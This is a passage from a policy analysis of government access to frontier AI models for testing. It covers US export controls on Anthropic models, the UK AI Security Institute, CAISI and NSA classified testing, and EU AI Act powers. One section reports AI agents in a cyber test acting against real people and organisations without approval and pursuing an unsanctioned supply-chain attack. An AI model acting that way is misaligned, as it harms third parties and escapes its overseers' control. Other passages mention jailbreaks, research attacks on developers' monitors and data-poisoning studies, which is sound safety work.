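The restriction's legal basis was thin. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, describes the instrument as an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the restriction covered foreign nationals of every country, and the letter named no military-intelligence use that the models would enable. The letter also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

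Even if the models were controlled technology, it was unclear whether letting someone use them counted as exporting them. American rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 sends questions and gets answers without seeing the weights or code. The bureau had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

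The Commerce Department's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. The rules do not treat the release of object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat a chat as a deemed export. At least one company sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

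The essay's most important concession for safety research is a footnote saying that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. The government's legal theory is therefore weakest against ordinary customers and strongest against researchers with the deepest access. A foreign evaluator who types questions into a model has a good argument that no export takes place. That argument mostly disappears if the developer lets the evaluator take the weights away to fine-tune them or inspect the model's internal computations. A court could rule for Anthropic's customers and still leave foreign institutes exposed to export controls.

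### Who lost access

Foreign researchers lost access to both models, and so did Americans, because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. The ban extended to cyber defenders at international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

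UK AISI tested both models before their release, according to a British minister who spoke in the House of Lords on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so the directive came too late to prevent those tests. While it was in force, the directive covered anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, which would include most of a British institute's staff. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Downing Street lobbied the White House for an exemption, which suggests that the directive contained none for allies. On 8 July Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, said that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". Narayan, the AI minister, did not dispute this in his reply (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business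 and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The directive therefore probably interrupted the institute's own work in June, but ministers spoke only of Britain's access in general.

The clearer loss of access came in September, without any published legal order. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to Byrne that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK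 agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's sources, cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either the policy was newer than the official claimed, or the American review of Astra had finished in time for that testing.

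The administration then reversed the decision, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed that testing had resumed but declined to promise that this would last, saying that people who rely on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

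The June directive took a released model away from everyone, while the September request kept unreleased models from one of the world's most experienced groups of evaluators. The request did more harm to pre-deployment testing, although it was not an order.

### The EU's powers and Britain's lack of them

UK AISI had no legal grounds to object, because its voluntary agreements give it no right to any model. In July 2025, a minister was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers and told the UK Parliament that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In the June Lords debate, one peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of both new models, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. He asked for a power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister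 again argued for relying on sector regulators and did not commit to the new power.

Anthropic's account of the tests differs in emphasis. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Both accounts may be accurate, since a narrow bypass can still be dangerous. Either way, the institute could only advise. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

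In the European Union, by contrast, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the EU AI Office require developers of general-purpose models to supply documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Act does not oblige the AI Office to announce each request for access, so it may have made requests that are not public. The Act shows that a legislature can grant these powers, but for now it is weaker evidence of how much access a regulator can get by using them.

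The Act also has two weaknesses as a tool for safety research. Its duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, so it gives the AI Office more power over released models than unreleased ones. According to RUSI, laboratories are also reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. UK AISI, which can't fine anyone, had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the public did. A legal right to test a model doesn't guarantee early testing, or that the developer's engineers will explain what the evaluators are looking at.

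Britain could pass a similar law. Such a law would have helped in September, because a developer required to give UK AISI access to a model would have had a reason to refuse the White House's request. It would have helped much less in June, because an American company can't lawfully ignore an American licence requirement to satisfy a British one. The company would probably withhold the model from Britain altogether. The EU AI Office would face the same problem if Washington issued another such directive.

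### Whether compulsion requires security housing

The AI Act is the clearest evidence that a government can compel access without a security agency. It gives the power to a civilian regulator, under a law about product safety and fundamental rights in the single market, and leaves national security to the member states. In the United States, the body closest to an intelligence agency's control has the least legal force, because section 3 of Executive Order 14409 forbids the requirement that supporters of security housing hoped for. The two American powers that did bind AI developers, the reporting duty and the export directive, were both exercised through the Commerce Department.

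Defenders of the security argument can fairly argue that it should be judged against what American politics allows. The administration had dismantled Biden's order, and fear of hacking persuaded it to ask for early access at all. That supports framing access as a security matter, but not housing the work in a security agency, since the same fear could have led Trump to give CAISI the job. And if the security argument could bring in the NSA but not make the review compulsory, it sways legislators and presidents less than its defenders suppose.

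The Congressional Research Service mentions another route to compulsion, a proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would mandate pre-deployment evaluation of certain models on grounds that have little to do with foreign enemies. Not all developers oppose compulsion. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that, two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. His list covered cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems and automated research that could speed up the other dangers, a much wider range than the NSA's benchmark covers. Compulsion would need an act of Congress, which a large developer's support makes somewhat easier to imagine.

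### Whether the powers opened access

The export directive did benefit the American government. The Commerce Department withdrew its demand for a licence after Anthropic accepted several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to the models and their safeguards. It also promised technical staff to work beside the evaluators, significant computing power, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks it discovers. If Anthropic keeps these promises, government evaluators will see models earlier and understand them better.

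It is unclear how much of this the directive caused. Anthropic describes the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had been talking to the administration for weeks before the letter arrived. Still, a company whose best model is offline has a strong motive to make generous commitments. RUSI's observation that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded" applies to every American developer after June. They may now share models with the government partly to avoid a similar directive.

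The commitments expand only some parts of research access. They cover abilities relevant to national security, benefit partners the government designates, and do not promise that anyone may publish the test results. Foreign evaluators lost access to a released model for 18 days in June, and UK AISI lost its place in the queue for unreleased models in September, both because US officials acted on security grounds. If "stronger access" means that the US government knows more, the use of these powers probably strengthened it a little by putting pressure on one company. But it closed off access for researchers elsewhere. Neither the directive nor the request came from an intelligence agency, so keeping the testing institute civilian would not have prevented either.

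## The United Kingdom before and after the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

UK AISI has operated under both a safety name and a security name, so its access to models can be compared before and after the change. Peter Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025, when the institute was 15 months old. It stayed under civilian control and developers still gave it access voluntarily, so a change in research access after that date might be due to the new mandate. It might also be due to the models becoming far more capable over the same months.

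### What the new mandate changed

Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had "always focussed on", but some of his plans were new. Besides partnering with the defence laboratory, UK AISI would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the public and businesses on defending their networks. Its new criminal misuse team would work jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

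Kyle widened the remit in other ways. He wanted the institute to test models from any country, "open or closed", and share its research with allies. He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that some risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The mandate therefore left room for alignment research.

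The clear loss was the institute's focus on bias and freedom of speech. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, told UKTN, a technology news site, that it was "simply incorrect" to treat transparency and bias as outside AI safety. He warned that the government might leave decisions about training data to the most powerful internet platforms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had earlier promised to tackle such harms through the AI Safety Institute, and that it was unclear who would do so now.

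The department replied that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". That is hard to reconcile with the promise Rishi Sunak made as prime minister when he founded it, quoted in The Independent, that it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. But the reply does fit what the institute had published. The index of its blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists 25 posts from before the renaming, and none has a title or summary about bias. Kyle seems to have withdrawn a promise more than he closed a programme, but this still matters because critics can no longer hold the institute to that promise.

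AI Now's warning about superficial scrutiny came from its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, and concerned military use. She took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier models, which have security flaws and can leak sensitive training data. UK AISI's public findings since then have been warnings more than reassurances. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. Khlaaf's concern about military use is harder to check, because none of the 72 summaries of later posts in the blog index mentions the defence laboratory. The partnership has either produced little or produced work that outsiders can't see.

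### Which models, when and how deeply

In February 2024 UK AISI reported that it had begun testing models before their release. That year the press reported complaints that developers were withholding models from the institute or supplying them late. How often this happened is hard to establish because, as Rost points out, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model. The institute published two pre-deployment evaluations under its old name, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 a month later.

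The published record of access is much longer after the renaming. In November 2025 the institute described alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind that December and began working with Microsoft in May 2026 on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. It had access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before the public did. It also tested open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it could do without anyone's permission. A research agreement doesn't guarantee access to every new model, but UK AISI was clearly working with more developers in 2026 than its two published evaluations from 2024 suggest it was then.

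Timing has been more of a problem for evaluators. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds its hacking tests, one of its researchers said that the team often had only a short window before release to learn as much as it could, which was part of the reason it chose automated tests early on. Short windows matter more as the tests get longer. In one test that the institute published in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per successful run, so twelve such runs one after another would take about three weeks. Testers with only a few days must run them side by side, and they have little time to start again if they find a mistake in the set-up.

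Access became deeper, at least for hacking tests. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 says that the institute tests models "with some safety filters disabled". In the December test, OpenAI's models had their cyber safeguards switched off. In July 2026 the institute described attacks on frontier developers' internal monitors, the systems a company uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. Evaluators can't attack these monitors with access only to the finished product, and the work helps show whether developers would notice a model acting against their wishes.

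The documented refusals came late. After Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request, ITPro counted two occasions within a month on which Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The complaints of 2024 were about companies' reluctance, but in September 2026 the main obstacle seems to have been the American government, and the institute's security name did not protect its access.

### Who takes part

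UK AISI has gained partners since the renaming. It has worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in a model's training data. It has also worked with the NCSC on how defenders can use frontier models, and in 2026 it agreed to collaborate with Australia's AI Safety Institute and the German government.

UK AISI's cooperation with its American counterpart, CAISI, is harder to judge. Rost writes that the international network of institutes has weakened because the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. Yet the network met in Seoul in July 2026, and the same month UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The two evaluations they published together in 2024 were of unreleased American models, which are much harder for outsiders to study. The institutes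 may still test such models together in private, but the public has seen less of that work.

Outside researchers rarely get access to the models themselves. They benefit through grants, tools and joint papers, which continued after the institute changed its name. For example, in October 2024 it invited applications for grants on "systemic" safety, which concerns AI's effects on society, and in April 2025, after the change, it announced 20 awards.

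### The research agenda, by subject

If the security mandate narrowed the institute's work, its publications should show it. The index of its blog, as it stood in late October 2026, contains 97 posts, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after it. Sorting each post into one group by its title and summary gives these counts:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and security (hacking, weapons, crime, safeguards) | 2 (8%) | 20 (28%) |
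| Models' own behaviour (alignment, control, autonomy) | 2 (8%) | 18 (25%) |
| Effects on people and society | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
| Testing methods and tools | 8 (32%) | 12 (17%) |
| General model tests, partnerships and news | 11 (44%) | 14 (19%) |

The shares for misuse and security grew, as critics expected, but the share for research on models' own behaviour grew almost as much. The shares that fell were for methods, partnerships and progress reports, which a new organisation tends to write a lot about. The earlier share for misuse is probably too low, because the last group includes three general tests of models from 2024, at least one of which covered hacking, chemistry and biology. Moving all three would raise the earlier figure from 8% to 20%. Another reader might sort some posts differently, and 25 posts are too few for precise percentages, but no reasonable sorting would show alignment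 disappearing.

The institute also studies a wider range of subjects without a human attacker than its new name suggests. Since the renaming, it has published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, whether models flatter their users and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. A large study of AI persuasion appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. The blog index may understate this research because it omits some work, including a persuasion study with Oxford University from June 2026. The voter study concerns misinformation, which Sunak had listed among AI's harms in 2023 and which critics expected the institute to stop studying.

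The institute's funding also suggests that its interests extend beyond security threats. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, a grant programme it organises with several partners. The programme's total funding had reached £27 million, compared with at most £4 million for the 20 systemic-safety grants, which were worth up to £200,000 each. Some of the alignment money comes from the partners, so the total is an imperfect measure of the government's own priorities, but a body concerned only with hostile states and criminals would have little reason to organise the programme.

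The two kinds of research have also begun to merge. In 2026 a test meant to measure what criminals could do with a model also produced evidence about what models do unprompted. Staff had given AI agents built on several models a cyber security challenge and access to the open internet. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during the test. In 10 of 122 attempts, about 8%, an agent had acted against real people and organisations without approval. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In October the institute published a study of why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

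Supporters of national-security housing could instead argue that developers might reasonably prefer a host with stricter controls, because in this incident a civilian institute let dangerous agents reach the internet. The argument has some merit, although the institute has since described changes to the security of its tests.

### Publication and the Zero Energy test

The institute posted more often on its blog under its security mandate. The blog index shows about two posts a month in the year before the renaming and about three and a half a month afterwards. The July incident was embarrassing, but the institute released its account and a full technical report a week after detecting the incident. It had also left a good deal unpublished under its old name. Its first public analysis of trends in evaluations dating back to November 2023 appeared in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December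 2025.

The institute is more guarded about some subjects than others. Its blog index labels only two posts as chemical and biological research, both from October 2026. One describes a way to make open-weight biology models safer, and the other examines whether coding agents can rebuild published biology tools. Neither measures how much a leading model would help somebody make a weapon. The trends report gave the general picture, including that some systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. The security mandate need not be the reason for this caution, since more detail would help an attacker.

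Secrecy would be easiest to defend in research on hacking, and an intelligence agency helped with the institute's most striking test of it. The test used Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that models can attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC helped to review its security design. The institute's earlier ranges were easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one called The Last Ones in April 2026, the institute said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon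 became the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-step simulations.

Zero Energy tested AI models on a better-defended network, modelled on a fictional research company whose corporate, management and research systems are separate. The network's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. Designers of such tests usually plant a weakness for the attacker to find, but here they planted none. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, with no login details, and had to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems without being told how.

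The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run of the cybersecurity simulation, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with one further GPT-6 Astra run lost to an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with $429 for its predecessor. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the testers had expected the simulation to resist every model released in 2026.

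Besides the scores, the institute published a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which is free to download and credits a team but no named authors. The institute disclosed that its own faulty router setting had given the models a better starting position than intended, inside the network's outer defences. It also acknowledged that no human defenders were watching, that it had switched off a built-in Windows protection, and that the software lacked the latest security updates. Few real companies keep everything on their own premises, as the fictional company in the test does. These admissions let outside specialists argue about what the result means.

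The NCSC took part in that argument publicly through a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, set out the limits of the test. Infosecurity Magazine quotes his warning that the results do not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. He also expected open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027, and advised companies to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

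The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it had yet to test other developers' models on the range. It called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It probably meant that longer runs or better tools would have raised the scores, but it might also have withheld some findings. Outsiders cannot tell whether ministers received a fuller version.

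Zero Energy is good evidence against the claim that security partners always bring secrecy. The subject was sensitive, the models belonged to an American company, and the NCSC, which is part of an intelligence agency, had reviewed the design, yet the institute published. However, the NCSC advised on the test and did not control it. Its job also includes persuading British companies to improve their defences, and a frightening public result helps with that. An agency that breaks into foreign networks might have wanted to keep quiet about what the models could do. A single published test is also little evidence of how many tests the institute has chosen not to publish.

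### Other explanations for the changes

Models became much better at hacking after the renaming. Computer Weekly reported in December 2025 that they could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier. The length of hacking task that models could finish without help was then doubling every eight months, and the institute found in 2026 that the pace had increased. Any government would have wanted more hacking tests, with or without a renaming. Developers would also have had more reason to seek outside help, since a missed flaw could do more damage. It is therefore hard to tell whether the new mandate caused the better access or the larger share of work on misuse.

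The same growth strengthens the evidence on secrecy, though. More capable models produce results that are more useful to attackers, which gives officials more reason to classify those results. If the institute published more anyway, the mandate can't have reduced publication much.

The institute was also young when Kyle renamed it. It spent much of its first 15 months recruiting, building tools and signing agreements, so one would expect it to test more models and publish more research afterward. Its budget and staff also grew. The "before" period is therefore a poor guide to what the institute would have done after February 2025 under its old name. It might have done just as much, or a government keen to please Washington might have cut it.

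Kyle insisted that the priorities had not changed, and the record largely supports him, except on bias. If he was right, the comparison has another weakness, because the smaller the real change in February 2025, the less anyone can learn from what followed it. A supporter of the security framing can say that the name protected the institute with almost no harm to research, while a critic can say that the name was irrelevant and that the institute's researchers, civilian ministers and open publishing habits kept the work broad. The British record fits both accounts, because no defence or intelligence body ever took control of the work or its results.

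## The United States from the AI Safety Institute to classified testing led by the NSA

Britain gave its institute a security mandate but kept it civilian. The United States went further, so its record is better evidence on the effects of security housing. From August 2024 the civilian AI Safety Institute tested models under agreements with two developers. In June 2025 it became CAISI, with a security mandate. From June 2026 the NSA led a separate, classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. CAISI kept testing models too, so it is not always clear which of the two federal programmes caused a change in access.

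### From two developers to five

CAISI's security mandate came with an interest in economic competition. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. The list does not include alignment, though secure deployment could cover some of it. CAISI's duties also include searching foreign models for backdoors and representing the United States against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, so it is partly an advocate for the industry whose products it tests.

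CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of developers with such agreements to five. They allow testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST said in its announcement that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Staff from other agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

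A month before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, CAISI therefore already had much of what supporters expect from a security agency, including unreleased models, reduced safeguards and classified testing, all inside the Commerce Department.

The public knows little about the evaluations. NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40, but it didn't list the models, break the total down by developer or say how many tests took place before release. If the count began in August 2024, CAISI completed about two a month. That is a respectable pace for a small centre, but the total could include brief checks as well as long investigations. NIST described "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements, but it didn't name any product that a developer had improved as a result.

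### Mythos and the timing of the agreements

Claude Mythos is the obvious alternative to the mandate as an explanation for the new agreements. Anthropic at first withheld the model from the public because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. On 17 April 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the government's use of Mythos with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the meeting and revealed that the NSA was using Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. CAISI announced its three new agreements in May 2026.

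By then the companies had reason to expect more demands. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported, citing the New York Times, that the White House was considering a formal role for the government in vetting all new models. Officials had already briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. A developer that expected some form of vetting had a motive to settle terms with CAISI, whose staff and methods other developers already knew.

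The security mandate explains the timing less well, because it was already 11 months old when the agreements came, though negotiations can take that long. Its influence is clearer in the terms, which CAISI rewrote to match its new instructions. Most likely, alarm over Mythos led the companies to negotiate, and the mandate shaped what they signed. Growing capabilities would also have encouraged agreements, since developers gain more from outside testing when their models can do more damage.

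The alarm over Mythos was about security, which helps the security argument by supporting the claim that officials and companies take hacking more seriously than other dangers. But the body that gained from the alarm in May was civilian.

According to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that intelligence agencies needed early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefence. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role in AI policy. In his view, the NSA's access should supplement the civilian institute's. This arrangement would strengthen research access as long as the NSA's programme did not restrict the institute's.

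### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

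The Journal's report cited several unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Hsiao and Gizmodo were both summarising the Journal, so their articles do not independently confirm its report. The administration did not deny the report. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

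The Journal's account suggests two motives for the order, concern that models such as Mythos might help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons, and a dispute over who would control the work. The Journal described the order as a victory for Bessent and Cairncross, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. If rivalry was the main motive, CAISI might have lost its say even if the order had put another civilian agency in charge.

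Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, thought that the secrecy of the NSA process was spreading. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she called the instruction censorship of a civilian body with a public mission. She accepted one reason for classifying the benchmark, that adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can detect. That reason does not cover most of what CAISI might publish. A report on how a released model handles chemistry questions, for instance, would reveal nothing about a classified hacking test.

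The timing and the reported link between the pause and the implementation of the order both support Hickok. The instruction is the best American evidence that a classified programme can reduce publication by an institute outside it. The evidence about the NSA's own role is weaker, because Cairncross works in the White House and no account attributes the instruction to the agency.

OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier, so at least one large developer wanted the civilian tester to grow while the government was reducing its public role. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) gives the text of the letter. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted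 it to work with CAISI, and he asked the officials to allow publication "to the extent possible".

Budd defended publication on grounds of national competition. He argued that American businesses could use CAISI's published research on security weaknesses in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models to avoid unsafe products, and that open findings help American researchers build better tests. His letter complicates securitisation theory's prediction that security arguments bring exemption from publishing, because he used rivalry with China to argue for disclosure, while other politicians could use it to demand secrecy.

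Other members of Congress took up the matter in August, but the instruction seems to have stayed in force for the reports that mattered most to outside researchers.

### What CAISI has published since June

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July and became public on 17 July. This order of events suggests that the halt had an exception from early on, rather than that it began after June.

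CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February 2026. NIST (2026) added that the model might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, although people who run their own copy can get around its safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in the same month as the GLM-5.2 evaluation.

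Some publications on methods and risks followed in the autumn. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed under a partnership with CAISI that began in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, with the best reaching about 67%. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway.

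The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. DualChem shows that work on a subject other than hacking continued, and that results about models can still reach the public through a private partner. But Scale published those results, so they don't show that CAISI is allowed to publish its own findings about American models.

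On 24 November NIST asked for public comment on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to testing uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Comments are open until 22 February. Anyone can read and criticize the draft, unlike a classified benchmark.

CAISI has continued to publish assessments of Chinese models, and its work on methods and guidance is also public, so the claim in the Associated Press on 8 November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. But the government has not visibly resumed publishing assessments of American frontier models, the models that most people use and that outsiders find hardest to examine.

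The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because CAISI had published little of this kind under its security mandate. The more than 40 evaluations were already unpublished in May. Its public capability assessments included one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST dates to April 2026, and Budd's examples were also Chinese. Agreements with developers may have required confidentiality, which would not apply to open-weight models. Still, this is a change from 2024, when the institute published evaluations of unreleased American models, and part of that change predates the NSA's involvement.

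### The NSA's programme since August

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework that sets out how the scheme works is unclassified, but the White House would not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Researchers outside those companies could not learn what a participating developer must provide or how the government would use it.

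Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, sued for the records and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of them redacted. The first page showed little more than that Kratsios and one other official were part of the discussion. The group planned to continue its case, so a court could still force more disclosure.

The participants are almost as hard to identify. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that companies do not have to disclose whether they have submitted a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra. Other developers may have submitted models without announcing it. Anthropic, for example, had promised government partners expanded early access when the Commerce Department lifted its export controls.

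The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He described many conversations with frontier companies but did not name them or disclose whether any had given the agency an unreleased system. His remarks also did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully running.

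"Access" in such a statement can mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's service, run a copy inside a government system, or get access for security tests of classified networks. A June directive required defence and intelligence agencies to form close partnerships with AI companies and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. An agency can satisfy that directive by becoming a customer, without any research access.

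The NSA was trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos model on the defences of American military networks and on finding weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. A wary developer might expect the second use from a spy agency. Yet the NSA had obtained special arrangements with Anthropic while the company was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department. So at least one developer did not refuse to deal with an intelligence agency over such uses. The Times reported less about whether the NSA learned anything about the model's safety.

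Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute in June. An intelligence agency that relies on a company's servers depends on the company being legally allowed to run them, just as a civilian institute does.

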